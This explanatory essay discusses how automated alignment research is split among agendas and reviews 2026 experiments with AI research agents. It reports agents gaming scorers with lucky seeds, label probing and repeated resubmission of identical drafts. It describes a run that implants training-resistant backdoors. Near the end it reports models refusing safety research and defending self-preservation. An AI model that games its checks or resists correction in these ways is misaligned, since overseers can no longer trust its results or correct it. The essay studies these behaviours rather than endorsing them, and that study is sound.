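# How to divide automated alignment research among competing agendas, and who should decide

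## Alignment agendas and automated researchers

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become too capable for people to check their work directly. It is part of AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, defines as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake because agreement pleased people during its training is misaligned in a small way. The larger worry is a system that behaves well in tests but covertly pursues something else once it has real power. *Our priority research areas*, a call for proposals from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides the work into stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous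 actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that never attempt them.

AI companies have begun to hand some alignment research to automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose methods, run experiments and report results. A company usually runs many copies of a single model, so some person or system has to decide what those copies work on.

### Why the field has competing agendas

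An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own account of what makes AI systems unsafe and its own methods for fixing it. Alignment mostly lacks the kind of test that eventually rules out some rival accounts in most sciences. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm to see what it does. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and competent people disagree about how much these reveal about what an advanced AI would do in that position.

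Alignment agendas differ in their basic assumptions. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind "iterative alignment", the routine practice of nudging models by optimising their output, including that AI development goes smoothly and that a model will find it hard to deceive anyone at the first attempt. The control agenda assumes nearly the opposite, that the first really powerful systems are misaligned and are actively working around the safety measures. Someone who holds the first view has little reason to spend five years on control, and the behaviour of today's models does not settle which view is right.

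The agendas compete more for effort than over which is correct, though. UK AISI's alignment team describes them as interdependent in its research agenda. A theoretical argument for a method needs experiments to support it, and both need engineering that makes the method efficient enough to use. These dependencies are often hard to spot, so other agendas may depend on one that looks dispensable.

Four agendas will serve as the running examples.

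For interpretability researchers, the problem is that people cannot see the computation behind a model's behaviour, which may look fine for bad reasons. They describe what happens inside a model, build detectors that read signs of lying from its internal activity, and develop ways to change its behaviour by intervening on its internals. The open questions in UK AISI's *Interpretability* suggest that progress would be a lie detector that still works on models more capable than those its builders had, and on models that developers have trained against it.

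Scalable oversight researchers see alignment as a problem of supervision, because people will have to judge work that they lack the expertise or time to evaluate. They develop protocols such as debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer before a judge, and weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. Progress would be a proof that the honest debater wins, even against an opponent whose arguments would take impossibly long to refute, and evidence that real training produces honest debaters.

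Alignment post-training treats the problem as a set of bad habits, such as flattering users or obeying disguised harmful requests, that developers can observe in a model and train away after its initial training. It produces training methods and data. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* gives examples such as training for consistency without human labels and reward models that are harder to exploit. The agenda makes progress when models fail less often, including on tests not used in training, without getting worse at other tasks.

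Agent foundations researchers see the alignment problem as conceptual, because nobody has precisely defined what it means for a system to have a goal, to reason about a world that contains it, or to accept correction. They produce definitions, theorems and impossibility results, mostly without running any models. Progress would be a definition that other researchers try and fail to break, such as a formal description of an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it.

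The boundaries between these agendas are unclear. UK AISI lists consistency training under post-training but also calls it unsupervised scalable oversight. Arb Research says that its interpretability category "isn't very conceptually clean". The catalogue also has dozens of entries beyond these four, and some of the mathematical ones are closely related to agent foundations without being part of it. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, for example, concerns how a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting.

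### One automated research run, from start to finish

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most detailed public description of such a run. One of its cases is sycophancy, which the paper defines as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

The run starts with a briefing that describes the behaviour the agents should fix in a small open model, lists the benchmarks (standardised tests) that will measure it with the model's current score on each, and sets out the rules. The agents never see the test questions, and the briefing omits one further benchmark that the experimenters hold back for later.

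Next, four "librarian" agents search the web and compile a shared survey of earlier methods. Five AARs, all copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then start work in parallel. Each one reads the survey and the current leaderboard, runs a new search, ranks a few candidate methods and writes a proposal for its top choice as a short paper, with a motivation, references, the training objective and the data. The system freezes this paper before any results exist, so the agent cannot invent a rationale afterwards.

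Before the experiment starts, a monitoring model checks the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, copies behaviour from the AAR or another frontier model, or has a larger model generate the training data. A second monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes. If the code passes both checks, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor and passes the result to a separate evaluator.

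The score works like this. For each benchmark the evaluator computes the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap. The evaluator then combines the closed fractions from the three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score. Fractions of 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the whole score zero. A method that significantly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following is disqualified regardless of its score.

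The result goes to a shared forum with a snapshot of the code, and the leaderboard updates. The other agents can read both and build on them. The agent then begins its next proposal in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it has tried. This continues for up to 48 hours or until scores stop rising. The experimenters then run the leading methods on the benchmark they held back and select the one that does best.

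Other set-ups give agents more freedom. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each of nine agents a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), along with access to a forum, shared code storage and a remote scoring service, and let the agents decide the order of their work. In both designs, however, people had chosen the problem before the first agent started. Chen and colleagues also define a method as a program that trains the target model and returns the result, so an agent that concluded that sycophancy calls for better oversight or better theory instead could not submit that conclusion.

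### Scorable and fuzzy tasks

This kind of loop needs a scorable task, which is one whose success a fixed measure can decide. Wen and colleagues call such tasks "outcome-gradable", and Bowkis and colleagues call them "crisp", meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer. An example from alignment is Wen and colleagues' version of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. Their measure, "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

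A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next AI system is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. There is no known correct answer to check that decision against. They add that people can do some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, without being able to say how. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement on them is systematically wrong, because a reviewer's approval is then not evidence of quality.

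The agendas each include both scorable and fuzzy tasks. In agent foundations, checking a proof is among the easiest research tasks to score, but deciding whether the theorem captures anything that matters about real AI systems is very fuzzy. Post-training has clear benchmark scores, but whether a benchmark tracks what a deployed model will do is an open question. Some fuzzy questions can be made scorable with effort, and UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes the work of turning abstract alignment problems into measurable tasks. The mix still differs a lot between agendas. An automated researcher can get through far more of a typical post-training project than of a typical agent foundations project before it needs a person's opinion.

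### What there is to divide

A laboratory that runs automated alignment research has three resources to divide among agendas. The first is agent time, the hours that copies of the model spend reading, proposing ideas and writing code. The second is computing for experiments, the processors on which agents train and test other models. The third is review hours, the time qualified people have to check the agents' work.

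Agendas need these resources in different proportions. The post-training runs above use half an hour of processor time and very little human attention per idea. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures, the kind that only appear when an AI agent works on something for days, to need many long and expensive runs. Agent foundations needs hardly any computing, but someone has to read every definition it produces carefully. So dividing one resource equally can leave an agenda short of another.

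A laboratory can start more copies of a model in an afternoon, but it cannot add reviewers who can tell a sound interpretability result from a merely plausible one as quickly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the weak-to-strong work, suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a large volume of machine-made research would then pressure reviewers to read fast, causing them to miss mistakes.

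The allocation problem is how to divide each resource among agendas when nobody can measure which agenda is right. The resulting portfolio is the set of agendas being worked on and the share of effort each receives. The danger is crowding out, in which some agendas lose effort because a model or its budget favours others, regardless of merit.

Human research communities get some diversity of agendas by accident, because people arrive with different training and convictions and are stubborn about them. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying of his own staff that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". A laboratory with two hundred researchers therefore has a portfolio of sorts before anyone plans one, whereas two hundred copies of one model have nearly the same convictions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the output of such agents to be more correlated than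 human work because the agents share weights (the numbers that training fixes inside a model), data and a training process. This is a difference of degree, since human researchers follow fashions too, and agents have the advantage that they will generally work on what someone tells them to. But someone has to decide what to tell them, and Bowkis and colleagues class steering a body of research, including dividing resources between directions, as itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. If a laboratory leaves that task to the model as well, the same convictions will shape both the proposals and the division of resources among them.

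### Method variety and agenda variety

"Diversity" in automated research can mean method variety, which is how many different approaches researchers try on one problem, or agenda variety, which is how many different agendas receive real effort.

Suppose five agents work on sycophancy. One fine-tunes the model on its own better answers, another trains it on pairs of good and bad replies, a third reweights the training data, a fourth edits the model's internal activity, and the fifth changes the loss function (the quantity that training minimises). Each agent uses a different method, so method variety is high. But if the laboratory is running nothing else, there is no agenda variety, because all five agents treat sycophancy as a bad habit to be fixed by retraining the model. Now suppose the laboratory puts one agent on each of the four agendas, and every agent picks the most conventional method.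 Agenda variety is then high, but there is no method variety within each problem.

The fourth sycophancy agent borrows a tool from interpretability, but it is still trying to raise a sycophancy score, and nobody will understand the model's internals any better if it succeeds. A quick count might nevertheless credit the laboratory with some interpretability research because of the tool. In a similar case in Anthropic's account, the experimenters suggested interpretability tools to one of the nine weak-to-strong agents as a starting point, but this did not change the problem the agent had to solve.

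Shannon entropy can measure either kind of variety. Wen and colleagues sort each idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training or data filtering, and compute H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the fraction of agents in each family. Nine agents in one family give 0 bits, and nine agents in nine different families give about 3.2. The same formula works for agendas if p is each agenda's share of effort. Four agendas with a quarter of the effort each give 2 bits, while a split of 97% for one and 1% for each of the others gives about 0.24, even though all four would appear on a list of active projects in both cases.

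*IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares research ideas from language models with those in human papers, makes a related distinction at a finer level, between pursuing the same directions as a research community and arriving at the same ideas within them. A population of agents can do well on one and badly on the other, so neither score is a good guide to the other. The 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers measured method families within a single problem, so a laboratory could get the maximum score on that measure while three of the four agendas received nothing.

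## Experiments in which copies of one model chose their own methods

In three groups of experiments from 2026, copies of one model worked on the same alignment problem and chose their own methods. In each group, many of the copies ended up doing much the same thing. It is less clear whether this hurt their results. Anthropic ran two of the three groups, in April and August, and got different answers to that question.

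### Weak-to-strong supervision, April 2026

In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues used two small open models, a weak teacher with half a billion parameters and a strong student with four billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using only the teacher's labels, some of which were wrong. The score was performance gap recovered. For example, if the teacher picks the preferred reply 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would reach 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap.

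Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. A team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each given a different suggested starting point, then reached 0.97 within five days, using about 800 hours of agent work in total.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two humans were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring service as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that this made the test set more like a validation set, the data that researchers use to choose between methods. The best of many attempts on such data will look better than it is. Some agents also cheated. They trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the luckiest, or worked out the correct label for a test question by changing their answer to it and checking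 whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

Two of the agents' methods were then put to a harder test, on mathematics and coding data not used in the search. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

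The gain disappeared at production scale. When Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method treats each teacher label as unreliable, uses the student's own preferences to estimate how likely the label is to be right, and retrains on the corrected labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they tried only the simplest way of measuring the model's preferences. Anthropic's plain-language account calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list its score as 0.78, below another method's 0.93. One trial of one method is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models, but the 0.97 has been shown only for one dataset and one pair of small models.

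### The same team without assigned directions

This experiment is relevant to the allocation problem because each agent on one team was assigned a direction, a suggested starting point that it received instead of choosing its own. The directions in April were deliberately vague. One agent, for example, was told to think about reweighting the training data. Wen and colleagues also ran a second team of nine agents with the same tools but no directions.

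The undirected team quickly settled on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, the team still reached almost triple the human score, which would be a little under 0.69. The directed team improved faster and finished with a much higher score.

To measure how varied the work was, the experimenters had Claude sort each agent's current idea into one of the eleven method families and computed the team's Shannon entropy at each step. An agent alone in its family contributes 1/9 × log₂ 9 = 0.35 bits, so nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits. If seven agents share one family and the other two are each alone in theirs, the shared family contributes 7/9 × log₂ (9/7) = 0.28 bits and the other two contribute 0.35 each, for a total of 0.99 bits.

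Entropy in bits is easier to picture when expressed as 2 to the power H, the number of equally used families that would give the same entropy. That number is 9 for the evenly spread team. It is almost exactly 2 for the 7-1-1 team, which has members in three families but is about as varied as a team split evenly between two.

Entropy depends on who sorts the methods into families and how finely they divide them. Nine agents with nine slightly different ways to reweight data would score 0 if "reweighting" is one family and 3.17 if each variant is its own family. Entropy also doesn't measure quality, so a team can raise it by assigning agents to approaches that have no chance of working.

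In this experiment, though, quite different approaches did work. Wen and colleagues describe five, all of which beat the human score by a wide margin.

| What the agent did | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Looked for a "truth" signal inside the student, favoured examples where it agreed with the teacher, then refined the student by trial and error | 0.93 |
| Estimated how likely each teacher label was to be right and retrained on the corrected labels | 0.78 |
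| Kept the half of the examples whose labels best matched the student's own sense of which texts are similar | 0.75 |
| Trained first on the labels the teacher was surest of, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Trusted labels less when the student had learned little from the example | 0.62 |
| Best published method after tuning by two researchers | 0.23 |

Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. On a problem like this, a team that commits early to self-training gives up options that nobody could have known in advance would work.

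The weak point is that each condition had only one team. The experimenters calculated the confidence bands on the entropy graphs by resampling individual agents within a team, and those agents were reading each other's findings throughout. The bands therefore can't show how a second undirected team would have done. It might have started with a better idea than self-training and finished near 0.9.

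### Ten alignment failures, August 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a much larger set of experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. This is a revised version of the paper whose sycophancy run was the earlier example, and they dropped the word "Reliably" from the original title. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The models they had to fix had two to seven billion parameters.

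The agents made progress on all ten. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per proposal. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers never saw results for their proposals, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

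They also tried a production-grade model, with more success than in April. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. The trial allowed new data but no new training methods, and both percentages cover only the ten failures the agent was working on.

Across all the runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, and for some failures the methods were very similar. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Chen and colleagues call each failure "a method monoculture", though the dominant method differed between failures.

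On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. Around the middle of the run, they switched together to preference optimisation once it scored better.

The 98% figure also slightly overstates how similar the methods were, because it counts only the main training method. About three quarters of the methods in the main sycophancy run added activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity away from flattery while it generates its training answers. Chen and colleagues also calculated entropy across seven to ten method families per failure, drawn from the literature on that failure. Averaged over the ten runs, entropy stayed near half its maximum. With eight families, that is 1.5 bits, equivalent to using just under three families equally. Most teams settled on one mechanism partway through,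 but those working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end.

### Did the lack of variety hurt?

Chen and colleagues report that how widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they scored. This is fairly thin evidence for a finding that seems to directly contradict the April result.

They compare how variety and the best score so far change over the course of a run. Variety stays flat or declines slightly while the best score keeps going up. But the best score so far can't go down, and it would rise whether the team was varied or uniform. The two curves would therefore look much like this whether or not variety helps.

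In an appendix they conclude nearly the opposite from the same data, that the exploratory phase is the productive one. They reason that the score reaches about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, when most teams have yet to settle on one mechanism. This doesn't follow either, because an agent that learned nothing would also make nearly all of its progress in the first quarter, with no change in variety. If its scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, its expected best after n attempts would be n / (n + 1), which is 0.97 after 37 attempts and 0.99 after 150.

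The sycophancy team was close to uniform and made the least progress, while the reward hacking team kept exploring and made the most. Exploration may explain the gap, but sycophancy may also just be harder to fix in a model with two billion parameters. Comparing ten failures with different benchmarks and target models can't separate the two explanations.

The leaderboard score may also not fully capture how safe a method is. Chen and colleagues audited some of the methods with Petri, a tool in which one model plays an adversarial user over several turns and a judge model rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. Both methods were safer than no training, but the winner was not measurably safer than the middle one. The audit covered only four methods on each of two failures, and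 Chen and colleagues present this as an open question. If this pattern holds more widely, a varied team could find methods that are safer in practice but score no higher.

A side experiment on sycophancy, in which the experimenters banned some methods, gives a better indication of how much agents can lose by converging on one method. Agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning, but free to build whatever data they liked, closed 4.5% of the gap. Agents also allowed to train the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. So the choice of method family mattered a great deal on this problem, and the agents that converged happened to choose a good one. If all five had settled on plain supervised fine-tuning, they would have wasted most of the run.

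### Human-written directions

Two further tests in August look more like the April comparison. In the larger test, the experimenters started 30 new runs from the 30 human proposals and compared them with 30 runs that had no proposal. The two groups performed about the same, overall and on the individual failures.

This result suggests that an experienced researcher's idea did not help much as a starting point on these problems, at least for agents who had already read a survey of the field. It is not evidence about variety, because all five agents in each guided run received the same proposal. The test compared a starting point written by a person with starting points that the agents chose, and sharing one human idea hardly makes a team more varied.

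The test of variety is smaller and covers only jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different one. They grouped the methods into eight families and measured the entropy across families over a sliding window of eleven consecutive methods. The teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with a shared idea at 1.5, but the difference was gone after about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, which is about the entropy of a window with ten methods in one family and one in another (0.44).

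Scores did not differ detectably between the three groups, though the teams with no human idea scored slightly higher. Different starting points had kept the team varied and raised its score in April, but did neither in August.

The two entropy figures measure slightly different things. Wen and colleagues' April measure compares what nine agents were doing at one moment, while Chen and colleagues' August measure compares successive proposals from a whole team. An agent that tries three families in a row adds variety to the August measure but counts toward only one family at any moment in the April one. Even so, a team with 0.4 bits over eleven consecutive methods has very little variety.

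### Repeated runs at Arcadia Impact

Low entropy within a team doesn't show whether another team would have settled on the same approach. If separate teams settle on different approaches, a laboratory can easily restore variety by starting several teams and keeping them apart. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has some discouraging evidence on this.

Arcadia runs fleets of four to six Claude agents. A typical run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions. Each submission contains a hypothesis and a result, and goes on a leaderboard that all the agents can read. The team has described three of these runs in detail and repeated two of them.

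In one of the repeated runs, the agents had to give a model a backdoor that would survive later training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The agents' first attempts reached the maximum score almost at once, so they built their own harder tests and improved their methods against those. Their final result was sound, and Arcadia considers this by far the most successful of the three runs. When Arcadia repeated the run with one agent fewer, the new team also decided that the score was useless, built stronger tests, and tried equivalent strategies.

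The other repeated run went badly. Arcadia asked the agents to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers are picking up their opinions from Claude, and language models graded the drafts. The agents soon noticed that the same text could get very different grades. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents were resubmitting identical drafts in the hope of a lucky grade. When the researchers told them to try something new, the agents made slightly larger edits, saw no improvement, and went back to resubmitting.

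For the repeat, Arcadia switched from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, changed the number of agents, ran it for 16 hours instead of 6, and did not intervene. The agents again resubmitted identical drafts. In both runs, they also relied mainly on the same unusual evidence, although nobody had suggested it. They looked through the code of Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, found that one of its test suites has a Claude model written into it, and calculated what share of the changes to Inspect's code Claude had written.

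The repeated resubmissions are weak evidence that the agents think alike. A noisy grader that keeps the best result rewards anyone who submits the same thing many times, and two teams of unrelated models, or of people, might have discovered this too. In the August experiments, 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed also consisted of rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. The Inspect calculation is stronger evidence, because the scoring gave the agents no particular reason to look there and the two teams had no contact with each other.

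Agents on the same team can also end up with the same methods by copying one another. In another Arcadia run, on teaching a model invented concepts, one agent stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. In the repeat of the blog post run, an agent that had restarted with an empty memory stopped resubmitting and began to gather data from a research forum. It lost first place on the leaderboard and promptly went back to trying to raise its score. The leaderboard, rather than the agents' beliefs about the problem, seems to have drawn them back.

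Two repeated runs, described in words and without entropy figures, can't establish how often separate teams converge. Both models in the blog post runs also came from Anthropic and presumably share much of their training, so switching from one Claude to another is a weak test of whether a different model would produce different ideas. Arcadia has not reported the stronger test, with a model from another developer.

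### Where the sameness comes from

Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence in August to the research literature. The agents read a shared survey before proposing anything, and their favourite method for sycophancy builds on a well-known paper from 2023. Human researchers read the same literature, and it seems to lead them to similar ideas. On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method shared the core idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

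Five people who had all just read the same survey would also agree to some extent, so the five agents' agreement can't all be blamed on their being copies of one model. The August experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the shared reading, because it never varied the model while keeping the reading constant. The experimenters did run one sycophancy team without the shared forum and another without the survey, but they compared the teams' scores and not the variety of their methods.

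How a laboratory could make the agents' methods more varied depends on why they are similar. If the survey is responsible, the laboratory could give different agents different surveys, and if the leaderboard is responsible, it could hide the leaderboard for a while. Similarity that comes from the model's training is the hardest to remove, because every new team consists of copies with the same training.

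### Why April and August disagree

Both Anthropic experiments found that agents left to themselves converge, and the August experiment found this across many more runs. Their results conflict on whether different starting points prevent convergence and whether preventing it has any benefit. The designs differ in many respects, so the conflict has several possible explanations, and neither experiment was set up to distinguish between them.

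One possible explanation is that the April directions were vague and the August ideas were specific. An agent whose direction is "reweight the data" can fail with one scheme and try another without leaving its direction. The August agents each received a complete proposal with a training objective, data sources and settings, which left little room to try something else if it scored badly. Some evidence from April supports this. While developing their system, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and the results were much worse. But those ideas were heavily skewed towards self-training, so the problem may have been the ideas rather than their specificity. It is reasonable to conjecture that vagueness made the difference, but the August experiment had no teams with vague directions to test this on.

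The August agents also had permission to abandon their idea. Their instructions told them to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but described it as "not a cage" if something else clearly won. This helps to explain why the variety disappeared within 20 methods. It doesn't explain why variety lasted in April, when the agents were also free to do as they liked after the initial suggestion. Another conjecture is that the difference comes from how the two systems ran. An August agent began a fresh session for every method and consulted the leaderboard each time, which might have pulled it repeatedly towards the current leader, while April agents organised their own work.

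The tasks also differ, which seems the most plausible explanation of the scores. In April the published methods were poor, with a best score of 0.23 even after a week of tuning, so an agent that followed the literature started from a weak method. The August failures mostly have published remedies that work reasonably well, and the agents received a survey of them. Agents lose little by converging when the obvious approach is good. The sycophancy restrictions fit this explanation, because they show how much the agents would have lost by agreeing on a worse family of methods. The August experiment also limited each method to about half an hour on one processor, which, as Chen and colleagues note, largely ruled out reinforcement learning, so there were fewer worthwhile alternatives to explore. Neither team ran the two designs on the same task, however, so this explanation remains a guess.

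The April finding rests on one team with directions and one without, which is too few to rule out chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated conditions in their own sycophancy experiments, the repeats differed from each other by more than the gaps of six to nine points that they were trying to interpret. The April gap of nearly 0.3 is on a different scale, though, and looks too large to dismiss. The August comparisons are more reliable, with 30 runs on each side and seven teams per group on jailbreaks, but a comparison with seven teams per group could still miss a modest benefit.

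The remaining differences include a newer model, five agents instead of nine, and two days instead of five. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. If so, the April result could already be out of date, since it came from an older model. It's also possible that Opus 4.6 would have managed without guidance on sycophancy.

On balance, there is good evidence for the convergence but not for the size of the benefit from assigned directions. Running several teams on the weak-to-strong task, some with vague directions, some with specific ideas and some with neither, would do much to settle how large that benefit is.

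### What the agents could not choose

People chose the problems in Arcadia's runs, as they did in the Anthropic experiments, so all three groups of results concern variety in methods. Weak-to-strong supervision belongs to the scalable oversight agenda and the ten failures of August belong to alignment post-training, but Anthropic's researchers decided to move from one to the other. The agents in Arcadia's backdoor run had the most independence, since they replaced the measure of success with their own, but they still spent the whole run on backdoors.

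A figure like 98% therefore can't be used to predict how agents would divide a laboratory's effort if they could choose among agendas. If agents favour whatever dominates the literature on a problem, they may also favour the agendas with the most papers. But agendas differ in ways that methods for reducing sycophancy do not, including how soon an agent gets a score back, and a model might well distribute its effort differently when choosing between fixing sycophancy and proving a theorem about debate. Testing this would require giving agents a budget and letting them choose among agendas, which none of these experiments did.

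## Why effort drifts toward agendas that can be scored

No one has directly tested whether whole agendas will lose effort, so the evidence is indirect. An agenda can suit automated researchers badly because it has no score for them to raise, because it has too little published work for them to draw on, or because the model is bad at the work or declines to do it. None of these reasons depends on whether the agenda is right about what makes AI systems unsafe. If the laboratory then funds agendas according to their results, a modest disadvantage can grow until an agenda gets almost no effort.

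### Agendas without a score

Loops like the one Chen and colleagues built need a score for every attempt, so a laboratory with spare agents will look for problems that already have one. In August, Anthropic had Claude work on failures that public benchmarks already measured, while calling it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research in general. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also acknowledged that the April problem suited automation because it had a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less clearly defined.

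These were sensible choices for a first trial, because it is hard to judge an automated researcher on a problem where nobody can tell what good work looks like. But they also affect which work is cheap to do next. The April team cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour by Anthropic's calculation. A second team on the same problem could reuse the scorer and would cost roughly the same. On a problem without a scorer, someone would also have to build one or read the results by hand, and the $22 an hour doesn't include that work.

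Bowkis and colleagues see a similar gap between alignment and research that makes models more capable. A developer working on capabilities trains a model, runs a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. Alignment researchers can repeat this cycle only on stand-ins for the behaviour they care about. The same gap exists between alignment agendas. Post-training has benchmarks for sycophancy, while agent foundations has no comparable benchmark for the quality of a definition.

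A score doesn't guarantee results, though. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for changes around January 2026 in the rate of public discoveries. Reports of security flaws in software rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI systems found at least 18 of those 39. Mathematics probably accelerated too, though this is harder to measure. But METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people compete to make a program faster or a file smaller, even though these contests have the kind of score that an automated researcher needs. In one contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, the five contributions attributed to AI made up a fairly small share of the progress.

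METR suggests several explanations, including heavier spending on AI in security, tasks that suit language models better, and discoveries that companies keep private. It also warns that progress may look fastest where it is easiest to count. A score makes it easy to run agents on an agenda and see what they achieve, so a laboratory could put a lot of effort into a scorable agenda for those reasons alone and get little in return.

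### Thin literatures and unfamiliar work

Automated researchers read the literature on an agenda before they propose anything, and the model has already learned from whatever part of it was in its training data. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, lists a shortage of data among the reasons a capable model might still fail at alignment research. The field is young, with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback.

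Some agendas give an agent much less to build on than others. Arb Research's catalogue for 2025 lists ten outputs under agent foundations, and a forum discussion from March 2026, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, reproduces the list in full. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of them and Alex Altair wrote two. The catalogue lists these as examples, not as a complete count, but two people account for six of the ten, so the field is clearly small. An agent that surveys it finds mostly the views of a few individuals, rather than a range of tested methods to combine, as it would in the literature on sycophancy.

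This could reinforce itself. If models do poorly on an agenda because they have seen little of it, laboratories will run fewer agents on it, and the next model will have relatively little new work to learn from. This is a conjecture, and the effect would be slower than that of a change in budget.

A model might also be biased toward some agendas. In 2024, one agent foundations researcher noticed that Claude kept bringing up Constitutional AI in conversations about unrelated alignment problems. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's technique of training a model on AI feedback guided by written principles. In one conversation, Claude also argued for studying neural networks weight by weight over more theoretical approaches. These are one person's impressions of models that are now very old, so they are weak evidence about the models that laboratories use as researchers today. But if a current model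 had the same bias, all of its copies would share it.

### Research that models declined

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found that some models refused to do the research. In each test, one model simulated an AI company's users and computer systems, and the model under test played a research assistant there. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the task (such as writing training data or summarising experiments), whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user.

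None of the four tested models sabotaged anything, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

The purpose of the research affected refusals the most. The two models refused far more often when the aim was, for example, to reduce a model's self-preservation than when it was to improve a model's mathematics. Whether the research would change the tested model itself made no overall difference. Sometimes the models objected to the direction of the research, arguing that self-preservation is sometimes valid and worth keeping. At other times they objected to taking part in their own training, or to making such broad changes without human approval.

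Many people would be glad to see an AI system insist on human approval. The objection to the direction of research is a bigger problem for allocation, because a model that defends self-preservation is a poor choice for researching how to get AI systems to accept shutdown.

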